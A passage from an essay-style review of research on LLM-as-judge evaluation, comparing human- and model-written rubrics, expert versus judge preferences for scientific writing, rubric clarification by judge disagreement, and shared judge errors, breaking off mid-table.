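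The human verdicts also seem to have stayed the same, as Sharma and colleagues don't mention anyone grading again with the altered criteria. If so, the judge and the annotators were using different criteria. The expansion prompt even included an instruction to add any missing information, which changes what a criterion requires. The experiment is therefore good evidence against letting a model embellish criteria that people have already settled, as RAND's model did when it split the essay rubric, but weaker evidence on whether long criteria are bad when people and judges both use them.

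### Changing the author

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares criteria written by people with criteria written by models. It uses 1,147 difficult pairs of answers from existing preference datasets, covering chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety. In many pairs, the worse answer is at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, is more neatly formatted or sounds more confident.

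The nine annotators were practitioners and doctoral students in computer science or related fields. For each instruction, two of them independently wrote yes-or-no items without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most of the final rubrics have four to six items. Each judge then chose between the answers in each pair with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, or with the human rubric. The figures are percentages of pairs judged correctly.

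| Judge | Human rubric | Own rubric | Human minus own | No rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.3 | 58.0 | 27.3 | 56.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.9 | 57.8 | 27.1 | 38.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.7 | 56.4 | 28.3 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2 | 59.3 | 24.9 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.9 | 54.6 | 28.3 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5 | 60.4 | 22.1 | 57.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.4 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 40.2 |

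Zhang and colleagues describe a gap of 27 percentage points, which they write as 27%. The mean gap over these seven judges is 26 points. The relative change is larger. For example, DeepSeek's accuracy rose by 47% when the human rubric replaced its own.

The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs. Two judges without a rubric did worse than guessing because the pairs were chosen to mislead, and a model-written rubric that rewards detail or formatting would favor the same wrong answers. The pairs also consist of chatbot answers rather than long reports.

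Still, the results are strong evidence that the human rubrics' advantage did not come from finer granularity. Three of the five model-based methods Zhang and colleagues examined wrote 13 to 15 items per question, far more than the annotators did. With only two randomly chosen human items, Gemini 3 Flash judged 75.4% of pairs correctly, 17 points above its result with its own full rubric. With up to eight human items, nearly all of a typical list, it reached 85.3%. GPT-4o-mini judged 64.5% correctly with two human items and 72.7% with up to eight.

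More items therefore helped when people had written them, though each item also added new information. Sampling more model-written rubrics did not help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when the number of rubrics rose from 4 to 32, and Gemini's barely changed. Asking the models to refine their rubrics repeatedly didn't help either.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the judges were at fault by having two people apply both kinds of rubric to 100 pairs. The people judged 92% of the pairs correctly with the human-written rubrics and 61% with the rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini's accuracy on the same pairs fell from 83% to 54%. The similar drops suggest that the criteria were the main problem, although testing the same people without a rubric would have made this clearer.

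### What the models' rubrics missed

Zhang and colleagues also compared the model-written items with the human ones. Depending on the method, the model-written lists contained only 26% to 54% of the human items. Between 54% and 76% of the model-written items matched no human item, and Zhang and colleagues call these "hallucinated".

The second range makes the models look worse than they are. If a human rubric has five items and a model writes 15, ten of the model's items (67%) are unmatched even when the other five cover the human rubric exactly. Some of those ten could be sensible. Missing items are a more serious fault, but there is no figure for how many of one annotator's items another would miss.

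In one example, a user asks what 120,000 will grow to over 30 years and gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the answer to ask for the missing rate. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3% scores higher than one that asks for the rate. In another example, a user wants code that converts every possible SQL database query to another format. The human-written rubric rewards an answer for admitting that this can't be done in full, while the model-written rubric penalises that answer as incomplete.

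In both examples, the annotators noticed something the request left unsaid, which doesn't take rare expertise. Some users would reasonably prefer an answer that states an assumption of 3% and does the calculation. The gap between human and model rubrics was smallest on instruction-following pairs, where the requirements were mostly explicit. On those pairs, human rubrics were 11 points better than Gemini 3 Flash's own and 8 points better than DeepSeek's.

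Part of the gap may come from the prompt. The model was told to write a checklist for whether a response "strictly and accurately follows all directives" in the instruction, which is a poor way to judge replies to harmful or impossible requests. On safety pairs, Gemini 3 Flash scored 25.3% with its own rubrics and 91.3% with human ones. A line in the prompt about refusing harmful requests might have closed much of that difference. But safety pairs are only 7% of the benchmark, so they account for about 5 points of Gemini's 27-point gap.

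Good criteria didn't prevent every error. In one case, a judge noted that an answer failed an essential item but still chose it because its explanation was better. Zhang and colleagues suggest marking which items are binding or giving items explicit weights, as ResearchRubrics does.

### General criteria are easier for models

Models' criteria match human-written ones much more closely when the criteria are broad dimensions. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, tested this with a procedure called GER-Eval. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, each wrote criteria for a whole type of task, typically five to eight, such as coherence and fluency, and then used them to score texts. On average, about 87% of the distinct criteria corresponded to a human-written one for instruction-following and conversation, 68% for biomedical summaries and 55% for news summaries.

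These matches are looser than those in RubricBench, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But models are plausibly better at recalling general criteria, such as that summaries should be coherent, than at inferring the unstated requirements of a particular request. If so, human authors become more valuable as rubrics become more specific.

Siro and colleagues also tested whether models apply their own criteria consistently. Each model scored the same texts with and without scored examples in the prompt. The table gives the correlation between the two sets of scores, averaged over the five models.

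| Texts | Model's own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following (HelpSteer2) | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Biomedical summaries (SumPubMed) | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Conversations (USR) | 0.68 | 0.93 |

News summaries were the only texts on which the models were more consistent with their own criteria than with experts' criteria. Siro and colleagues report correlations above 0.8 for most combinations of model and dataset, but their table shows correlations that high for only eight of the 20 combinations. The results give little support to the idea that a model understands its own rubric better than one written by a person.

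Consistency also doesn't guarantee agreement with people. When the models used criteria written by people, their scores correlated with human scores at about 0.8 to 0.9 on instruction-following and conversations, about 0.5 on news summaries and below 0.3 on biomedical summaries. The models had the most trouble with criteria about factual accuracy, and better wording can't make up for facts the judge lacks unless the rubric items state them.

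### Borrowing rubrics from similar questions

Besides the four-level experiment on HealthBench, Dhole and Agichtein tested whether a model writes better rubrics after seeing some by physicians. They had Qwen3-14B write rubrics for 300 HealthBench conversations after giving it no examples, 20 physicians' rubrics chosen at random, or the rubrics from the 20 most similar conversations. They call the last method RubricRAG, after retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant texts and adds them to a prompt.

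A judge then scored physicians' replies with each rubric. The correlations below are with the scores the same judge gave using the physicians' rubrics.

| Rubric | Rank correlation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Model, no examples | 0.426 | −0.035 |
| Model, random examples | 0.466 | 0.397 |
| Model, similar conversations | 0.545 | 0.408 |
| Physicians | 1 | 0.366 |

Without examples, the model missed 56% of the physicians' items, and 56% of its own items matched none of theirs. Retrieval lowered these figures to 41% and 42%. The rates depend heavily on how similar two items must be to count as a match. With a looser threshold, only 9% of the model's items were unmatched without examples, and 3% with retrieval.

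The negative average score suggests that the model without examples gave negative points to good behaviour, which is a simpler fault than missing medical knowledge. For the woman in labour at a rural health post, it wrote five items worth a total of 17 points and five worth a total of −17. All the negative items describe good behaviour, such as "does not downplay the urgency", so a perfect reply would lose points for each one and score (17 − 17)/17 = 0.

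Random examples alone brought the average score close to the physicians', probably because they showed the model how negative points work. Examples from similar conversations raised the correlation further, from 0.466 to 0.545, so their content helped as well as their format. In the childbirth case, the retrieved rubrics led to more specific items about preparing for transport. The new rubric still had one negative item that described good behaviour, and four of its 12 items repeated the advice to urge a transfer or not delay it.

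Training the model on physicians' rubrics made the wording of its rubrics more like theirs, but the scores from the two sets of rubrics correlated at only 0.457. Similar wording is therefore a poor sign that a rubric will grade like an expert's. All these correlations compare one rubric's scores with another's, so they don't show how well the scores match a physician's overall opinion of a reply.

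RubricRAG still needs experts, since it draws on rubrics that physicians wrote for other patients. It applies their work to more questions, and would presumably help less in a field with no collection of expert-written rubrics.

### Expert references and the CLEAR procedure

Experts can also supply the facts against which a judge checks each item. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *EXPERTLONGBENCH*, collected 1,050 examples of 11 professional tasks, such as summarising a legal case or writing a clinical note. Each has a reference text by a person. Their grading method, CLEAR, works as follows:

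1. Experts write a rubric for the type of task, or the researchers refine an established one. The rubric for legal summaries has 26 items, including the cause of action and the remedy sought.
2. GPT-4o reads the reference and extracts the information for each item, or writes "N/A" if there is none.
3. Qwen2.5-72B does the same for the text under evaluation.
4. For each item, GPT-4o checks whether the candidate's entry contains everything in the reference's entry, and the reverse.
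5. Recall is the share of items that pass the check for the reference's content. Precision is the share that pass the reverse check, and F1 combines the two.

If 10 of the 26 legal items pass the recall check and 8 pass the precision check, recall is 0.38, precision is 0.31 and F1 is 0.34.

The reference makes a large difference to the scores. On legal summaries, Gemini 2.0 Flash included something for 94% of the items, but its F1 was 13%. A checklist that covered only whether a summary mentions the remedy sought would have given these summaries far too high a score.

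However, CLEAR grades strictly within each item. In one example from its prompt, a reference lists the dates of 17 court decrees, and a candidate that gives 15 of them fails the item, just as it would if it gave none. Scoring each date separately would be fairer, so even an expert's 26-item rubric can be too coarse in places.

Low scores can also reflect requirements that were missing from the model's instructions. When Ruan and colleagues added the rubric to the instructions for a legal statement of facts, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 6.2% to 32.5%.

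For two of the tasks, people checked whether the extracted information was faithful to the text, and it was in at least 95% of cases. For the comparison step, Ruan and colleagues measured only agreement between models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with a kappa between 0.81 and 0.89, so they applied the rule similarly, but an expert might still grade differently.

Ruan and colleagues also had GPT-4o write checklists for three of the tasks and inspected the 49 items. They judged 16 to be subjective, 8 unsuitable or redundant, and 7 too coarse. One item was whether a legal expert had reviewed the summary, which can't be determined from the summary itself. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy figures from RubricBench, because GPT-4o was given only a general description of each task and the people who inspected the items knew it had written them.

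### Cost, and the case for model-written criteria

Sharma and colleagues spent more than 2,800 hours on ResearchRubrics, or about 28 hours per question, though that total may include grading as well as writing. The time per report depends on how often a rubric is reused. If it is used to grade three reports, 28 hours comes to more than nine hours per report, and if it is used for 300, less than six minutes.

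A rubric for a type of task takes even less expert time per case. The one for legal summaries took experts over ten hours and serves 100 cases. The references take up most of the expert time in CLEAR, since a skilled lawyer can need more than ten hours to summarise one complex case. Neither benchmark measures how much accuracy a judge would lose by using criteria written by a model, so the best estimate of the gain from expert criteria remains the 26 points on RubricBench's difficult pairs.

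Model-written criteria cost almost nothing, and all seven judges on RubricBench scored higher with them than with no rubric. The gain was 19 points for DeepSeek and between 1.6 and 6.5 for the others. Better methods give the model more than the question to base its criteria on. *OpenRubrics* (2025) trains a rubric writer on criteria derived from comparing preferred and rejected answers, after filtering out criteria that don't reproduce the preference. RubricBench's version of the method used only a prompt, so its results don't show what the training adds.

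*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared three kinds of rubric for scientific questions. Rubrics from its automated method won 70% of their matches, while rubrics based only on a model's own knowledge won 40% and human-written ones won 28%. Win rates don't show how much closer a judge would come to people's grades, but the result is a reason not to treat any human rubric as the best possible one.

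Some claims of progress are hard to compare because papers handle ties differently. On RubricBench, *Rubricon* (2026) counts only comparisons in which the two answers' rubric scores differ by more than 0.10. This excludes 38% to 54% of comparisons, depending on the method, so each method is evaluated on a different set of pairs. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) instead has the judge pick the better answer on every rubric item, even if both answers pass it.

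*Rubricon* also shows that the length of a model's list can depend very little on the task. Experts wrote an average of 7 items per question for one dataset and 31 for another, while one way of prompting a model gave about 20 for each of the four datasets compared. A person with limited time might therefore help more by writing the two or three items that decide whether an answer is acceptable than by tidying a model's list of 20. The results with two human items on RubricBench support this for short answers, but a long report can fail in more ways, and two items would leave most of them unchecked.

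## Scientific writing: what experts value and general rubrics miss

Whoever writes the criteria, experts in the field are the obvious people to decide which scientific text is better. But an expert can write a reference text, choose between two texts or score a text one aspect at a time, and these kinds of evidence can support different conclusions.

### Model-written sections and expert originals

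In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a Meta paper, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) treated published writing as the standard. They removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from computer science papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 served as both writers and judges.

Without a rubric, the judges preferred the model's section to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writer and judge. These percentages equal 33 and 44 out of 52, so the test probably used the paper's small set of 52 sections from 13 papers. Position bias is unlikely to explain the preference, because the judge compared each pair in both orders and a win counted only if the verdict stayed the same.

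With a standard rubric, the model's section scored higher every time. The rubric was already task-specific, since a model wrote four to six weighted criteria for each paper, naming the claims, methods or results that the missing section should convey. The judge scored each criterion from 0 to 10. In effect, this measured coverage, so it rewarded "mini-papers", which restate material from the whole paper, and penalised human authors for details they had left out on purpose.

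Extra length can't explain the result either. In early tests without a length limit, models wrote up to three times as much as the human authors and tended to score higher. In the main test, the scoring formula penalised sections that differed too much in length from the original, which could only lower the model's score.

### Fitting a rubric to expert writing

To correct the judge, Li and colleagues developed "expert-aligned rubrics":

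1. A model follows a set of instructions to write a rubric for the missing section.
2. A judge scores the human and model versions with that rubric.
3. Another model, Kimi K2.6, sees the average scores and the judge's reasons, starting with the pairs where the human version did worst. It rewrites the instructions to increase the human version's lead.
4. The cycle repeats, and the researchers keep the best instructions.

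In the first trial, this process used 32 sections from eight papers, with 20 sections from five other papers held out. On the held-out sections, the human versions began 4.2 points behind and were 2.76 points ahead after the best of seven rounds. Choosing the best round on such a small set probably overstates the gain. In a separate comparison with GPT-5.6 as judge, the human versions led by 1.79 points.

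The number of criteria barely changed, so finer granularity can't explain the reversal. The new instructions give 35% to 40% of the weight to including only what belongs in the section, and the rest to selecting the right material, conciseness and precise detail. If the four weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, an introduction that is perfect except for one detail that belongs elsewhere scores 8 out of 10, because the instructions cap the first criterion at 5. It scores 6.5 if the judge also applies the cap to the second criterion.

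The learned criteria are also less specific to the individual paper. On RubricBench, question-specific items helped judges a great deal, but those items described what a good answer needed. Meta's original criteria described the paper's contents, most of which a good abstract leaves out.

Some of the new rules are questionable. One forbids exact numerical results in introductions, although the same Meta paper gives them in its overview of another experiment (a rise from 29.9 to 43.0). The instructions also call for rubrics that separate excellent human writing from competent model writing. A rubric could do that by penalising habits typical of models, even if those habits don't bother readers.

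To test whether the rubrics measure quality, Li and colleagues grouped human papers into three quality levels. Sections from high-quality papers beat GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points, those from medium-quality papers by 0.95 and those from low-quality papers by 0.37. This is the expected order, but the quality ratings apparently came from Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model that also wrote the rubrics. It would also be surprising for even the low-quality papers to beat GPT-5.6 if the rubrics measured only quality.

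### Training a model on the rubrics

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B to score well on the rubrics. After the first round, they made a second set of rubrics that targeted the trained model's weaknesses and trained it on both sets. They used a third set only for testing. GPT-5.6 judged the outputs, and the scores are scaled so that the human originals get 10.

| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
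|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen, one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen, two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

The paper ranks writers by their lowest score on any set of rubrics, which puts the trained Qwen first with 9.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 second with 9.4. But Claude's lowest score is on the first set, which Qwen was trained on. The two tie on the third set, though the researchers fitted that set to Qwen's remaining faults, so it may be unusually hard on Qwen.

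The human authors score well above the once-trained Qwen on the second rubrics, but below the untrained Qwen and six other models. A rubric that separates experts from one model may therefore be a poor measure of expert quality in general.

The method also had mixed results on other kinds of writing. After one round, Qwen's score rose from 2.8 to 8.2 on continuing stories by prize-winning novelists, but only from 2.7 to 4.0 on Wikipedia sections, where GPT-5.6 scored 8.9.

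The story rubric also missed a large change in style. Training doubled Qwen's average sentence length from 13.4 to 27.1 words, while the human average was 17.1. Li and colleagues then added a program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths, paragraphing and punctuation. Qwen's average fell to 19.7 words, but the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

### Whether the expert's original is better

Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced that they had "solved the AI slop problem". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that the human evidence for this claim was 38 judgements, 18 of them by authors rating sections of their own papers. The authors preferred the trained Qwen to the untrained version by 16 to 2 on papers and 19 to 1 on stories, without knowing which was which.

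If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as 16 to 2 would occur about once in 760 tries, so training probably improved the writing by these readers' standards. But the readers had developed the method and knew which faults it was meant to remove. They also never compared either version with the expert originals. There is no human evidence here that the originals are better than GPT-5.6's sections, or that the learned rubrics match readers' judgements more closely than the first ones did.

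Experts don't always write the better text. King and Worthington (2026) found in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI-written reviews of journal articles were better than reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that former journal editors who compared the reviews blind preferred the AI versions in the large majority of cases.

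Other comparisons had different results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. Peer review also differs from abstract writing, because a review benefits from being thorough while an abstract has to leave out most of the paper. But Meta's procedure assumes that the human text is better. If it were applied to reviews where the AI's version was better, it would search for criteria that favoured the worse text and count them as improvements.

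A more direct test would have specialists choose between original and model-written sections without knowing the source. The researchers could then check which rubric better predicts the specialists' choices.

### What specialists noticed in 2024

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) had earlier collected similar choices about health advice. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared answers by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 to 25 questions in each field, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

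| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with specialists | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with specialists | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with lay people | 80% | 80% |

If the judge had been tested only against lay people, it would have looked considerably better than it did against specialists. It is much less certain that telling GPT-4 to act as an expert helped, because the gain of four percentage points amounts to one question out of 25. Agreement on single aspects, such as accuracy and clarity, ranged from 40% to 80%, but each aspect had only about ten questions in each field.

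The specialists' explanations are more informative. A dietitian objected to a misleading claim about carbohydrates, and a psychologist objected to an answer that suggested a diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. Another psychologist preferred a short list of symptoms because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder and a longer answer could cause needless worry. GPT-4 often missed harmful or inaccurate advice, mostly repeated details from the answers, and treated more detail as greater clarity.

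This resembles the preference for coverage in Meta's first rubric. However, GPT-4 generated its explanations after choosing, so they may not be the real reasons for its choices. GPT-4 is also far behind current models.

### Ranking systems and grading single reports

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, from the Allen Institute for AI, tests whether experts' overall preferences can validate scores on separate dimensions. It examines ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of real users' questions about computer science. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores each report on four metrics, and the final score is their average:

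- Answer recall is the share of points in the question's rubric that the report covers.
- Answer relevance is the share of paragraphs that address the question.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that at least partly support the claims they accompany.
- Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support.

The researchers hired five annotators, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. Four specialised in computer science and one in mathematics. For each of 200 questions, two annotators ranked reports from three systems by overall preference, with ties allowed. This gave 600 pairs of reports.

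The annotators agreed with each other on 55.0% of pairs, and the judge's final score agreed with them on 51.6%. Each pair has three possible outcomes, so even 55% is well above random guessing. (The paper states that half credit for cases where only one annotator declared a tie would raise human agreement to 82.9%. But half credit on all the other 45% of pairs would raise it only to 77.5%.)

The benchmark was better at ranking systems than at comparing single reports:

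| System | Experts' rank | Benchmark's rank |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 (Allen Institute) | 1 | 1 |
| ScholarQA-CS2-SFT (smaller version) | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3 | 5 |
| STORM | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

Of the 15 pairs of systems, the benchmark ranks 11 in the same order as the experts and four in the reverse order. This gives a Kendall's tau of (11 − 4)/15 = 0.47. The paper reports 0.40, possibly because it averages results from two sets of questions. For individual reports, tau was only 0.25.

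System rankings are more accurate because random errors partly cancel out across questions. If a judge prefers the better system's report on 60% of questions, that system will win a majority of 100 independent questions about 97% of the time. A consistent bias doesn't cancel out, though. Three of the four wrong pairs involve Elicit, and leaving it out raised the reported tau from 0.40 to 0.70. The researchers had converted all the reports to one format, which may have made Elicit's less appealing to the annotators.

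Agreement also depends heavily on which systems are compared. On single pairs, the judge agreed with experts 83.7% of the time when the two systems differed greatly in quality, but 43.4% when they were the two closest to the top. Changing the judge had a much smaller effect. Five alternative judges, including GPT-5 and two versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with experts on 51.5% to 57.1% of pairs.

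### Testing a metric against its own labels

In two further tests, annotators scored each report on the four metrics before giving an overall preference. They marked irrelevant paragraphs, rated coverage on a five-point scale and checked the citations for five to eight central claims. In one test, with 60 pairs of reports, the four computer scientists chose existing questions near their expertise. In the other, with 75 pairs, all five annotators wrote questions on topics they knew very well.

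The table gives the judge's agreement with the annotators' overall preferences and with their scores on the same metric.

| Judge's score | Chosen questions, preference | Chosen questions, same metric | Own questions, preference | Own questions, same metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
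| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Mean of all four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

Answer recall looks useless when compared with people's overall preferences, but it does much better when compared with their own ratings of coverage. A reader can agree that a report covers everything and still prefer another with better sources. The annotators also valued different things. One annotator's preferences most closely followed their own scores for relevance and coverage, while another's followed citation recall and relevance.

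Researchers should therefore test a dimension score against human scores on the same dimension. If the score agrees poorly with overall preferences, the judge may be measuring the dimension badly, or it may be measuring it well while readers care more about something else. ResearchRubrics has the opposite gap because it includes human verdicts on single items but no overall grades.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the agreement rate counts matching ties as agreement. The researchers set the judge's tie threshold so that the judge tied about as often as the annotators did, and this threshold can differ between comparisons. On the annotators' own questions, the agreement rate for answer recall rose by about 35 points, but Kendall's tau rose only from 0.09 to 0.21. On the chosen questions, tau rose from 0.00 to 0.49. Citation precision shows no consistent benefit from matching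 labels.

Labels for the right metric can still mislead if people and the judge grade different material. The annotators chose which claims to check, so their citation scores covered different claims from the judge's. In a follow-up, 15 researchers graded 80 claims that the judge had also graded. They agreed with the judge on 69% of verdicts about whether a claim was fully supported and on 75% of those about whether a citation supported its claim. The judge was more lenient in 85% of the disagreements. These rates aren't comparable with those in the table because they measure agreement on single claims rather than on comparisons between reports.

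### How much expertise the annotators need

The paper concludes that LLM judges agree more with people who have nearby expertise than with deep experts, since agreement on the final score was 65.0% for chosen questions and 57.3% for the annotators' own questions. This evidence is weak because the 7.7-point gap is smaller than its standard error of about 8, even if every pair is treated as independent. The second test also used different questions, an additional annotator and another system in place of Elicit.

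In another follow-up, experts reconsidered 151 disagreements with the judge about relevance, after seeing the judge's reasoning where available. They insisted on their own answer in only about one in six cases. They more often switched to the judge's answer on questions near their expertise, and more often called the disagreement subjective on their own questions.

The researchers recommend choosing annotators to suit the purpose of the test. A metric that depends on detailed knowledge needs specialists in the exact topic, who can write the questions themselves. If the judge is meant to predict how a general researcher would grade a report, people with related expertise may provide better labels.

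## Clarified rubrics that make judges agree with each other but not with people

Specialists' time is expensive, so it would help to improve rubrics without collecting new human labels. One idea is to have several LLM judges evaluate the same texts, then clarify the criteria on which they disagree. If unclear wording causes the disagreement, clearer wording should bring the judges closer to one another, and perhaps to people too. Han and Kim tested this on three datasets. On one of them, the judges moved closer together but no closer to the human experts.

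### Rewriting only the disputed criteria

The procedure uses no human labels:

1. Claude Opus 5.5 splits the rubric for each dimension into short sub-criteria.
2. Five judges apply every sub-criterion to a fifth of the texts and give brief reasons.
3. For each sub-criterion, the researchers calculate how often the ten possible pairs of judges give different verdicts. If three judges pass a text and two fail it, six of the ten pairs disagree.
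4. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrites the most disputed sub-criteria once each, up to five per dimension and never more than half of them. It sees the texts that split the judges and the judges' reasons. Where possible, the researchers attach examples of a text that every judge passed and one that every judge failed.
5. The judges grade the remaining texts with the edited rubric.

Almost any edit that adds context or examples might raise agreement, so as a control, Han and Kim had the same model rewrite an equal number of the remaining sub-criteria, chosen at random regardless of whether the judges had disagreed on them.

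The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They graded 400 news summaries from SummEval, 360 conversational replies from USR, and 1,000 cases from the set HealthBench used to check its grader. The summaries and the USR replies are only a few sentences long, so the results may not apply to reports.

Han and Kim preregistered their hypotheses and tests. They counted a rise in Krippendorff's alpha between judges as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. They measured agreement with people using Kendall's tau on SummEval, macro F1 on HealthBench and rank correlation on USR. The table shows how rewriting the disputed criteria changed each measure, with confidence intervals in brackets.

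| Dataset | Alpha, against original rubric | Alpha, against random edits | Agreement with people, against original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

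On SummEval, the choice of criteria clearly mattered, since random edits barely changed alpha. Neither of the other datasets met the criterion for an effect. The fall in human agreement on HealthBench is not significant after correcting for the nine tests.

HealthBench was a weak test of the method, because the model rewrote only five of the benchmark's 34 shared criteria, and those five covered 15% of the graded cases. To raise alpha by 0.05 overall, the rewrites would have had to raise it by about 0.33 (0.05/0.15) on those cases.

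Another condition, directly relevant to granularity, presented the original rubric as a list of sub-criteria without rewriting it. This slightly lowered alpha on SummEval (from 0.577 to 0.556) and HealthBench (from 0.375 to 0.358), though only the SummEval drop is clearly larger than chance. The list made almost no difference on USR.

The list format also complicates the main result, because the edited rubrics were lists too. On SummEval, tau with the experts was 0.501 for the original rubric, 0.480 for the plain list, 0.494 after edits to disputed criteria and 0.516 after edits to random ones. Rewriting may therefore have helped a little, but only enough to offset the effect of the list format.

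Random edits gave higher agreement with people than targeted edits on all three datasets, though none of the differences is statistically clear. The reason could be that more of the randomly chosen criteria received examples (16 of 23, against 12 of 23 for the targeted ones). This is probably because an example requires texts on which all the judges agree, and these are rarer for the most disputed criteria.

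The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, but the SummEval results don't support the explanation that agreement rose because the edits suited Claude. Agreement (weighted kappa) rose by 0.050 among the three Claude judges and by 0.076 among the three small judges, which come from different companies.

### How rewriting can fix the wrong reading

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a judge has to choose one interpretation of a vague rubric term, such as "valid justification", to apply it. An editor that clarifies the term makes this choice for every judge.

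Suppose that, for the bus item "mentions the loss of range in cold weather", 60 out of 100 reports give a figure for the loss, 20 mention it without a figure and 20 leave it out. People accept any mention, as do three judges, but the other two judges require a figure.

| Version of the item | Agreement between pairs of judges | Average judge's agreement with people | Majority's agreement with people |
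|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88% | 92% | 100% |
| Rewritten to require a figure | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Rewritten to accept any mention | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The judges agree perfectly under both rewrites, so their verdicts can't show which one matches people's reading. Human labels for a few of the 20 disputed reports would be enough to tell. Han and Kim recommend this combination, using disagreement between judges to find the unclear criteria and a small set of human labels, or the original instructions to annotators, to decide what those criteria mean.

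The last row also suggests how Han and Kim's test could have missed a benefit. The average judge improves from 92% to 100%, but the majority is already right and can't improve. Their figures for agreement with people use the combined scores of all five judges, so clearer criteria might have helped individual judges without changing these figures much.

A search for disagreement also misses any criterion that all the judges misread in the same way. In preliminary checks on the HealthBench criterion that forbids asking the user for more information, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both wrongly passed a reply that consisted only of questions. Haiku's verdict was "met" even though its explanation correctly stated that the reply should fail. The later search did not select this criterion for rewriting.

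Even when a judge is checked against human labels, the result depends on who provided them. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 SummEval summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's scores did. Han and Kim's SummEval result therefore applies to agreement with experts, and it might have been quite different with the crowdworkers' labels.

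### Errors that judges share

Adding judges cancels errors only if the judges make different ones. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) looked for shared errors in five judges' scores for 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people had rated each answer. The table gives average correlations between pairs of graders.

| Rubric | Two judges | A judge and a person | Two people | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
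|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |

For task quality, which covers requirements that a grader can verify, the judges agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other. On the other two rubrics, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but they agreed much less with people. Measuring only the agreement between judges would not have revealed this difference.

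Mukherjee and colleagues describe the second pair of rubrics as subjective. That term fits hallucinations only loosely, because whether an answer contains an invented fact is a factual question, though often hard to check. Only one rubric is of the verifiable kind, so the boundary between the two kinds is uncertain. The gap between judge–judge and judge–person agreement varied greatly by language, from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu.

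They then tested whether a larger panel would help. They held out one person at a time and compared both that person and the judges with the average of the other two. They express each correlation r as an angle θ, where r = cos θ, so 0° is perfect agreement and 90° is none. Converted back to approximate correlations, the results are:

| Rubric | One judge | Average of five judges | Unlimited similar judges (extrapolated) | Held-out person |
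|---|---|---|---|---|
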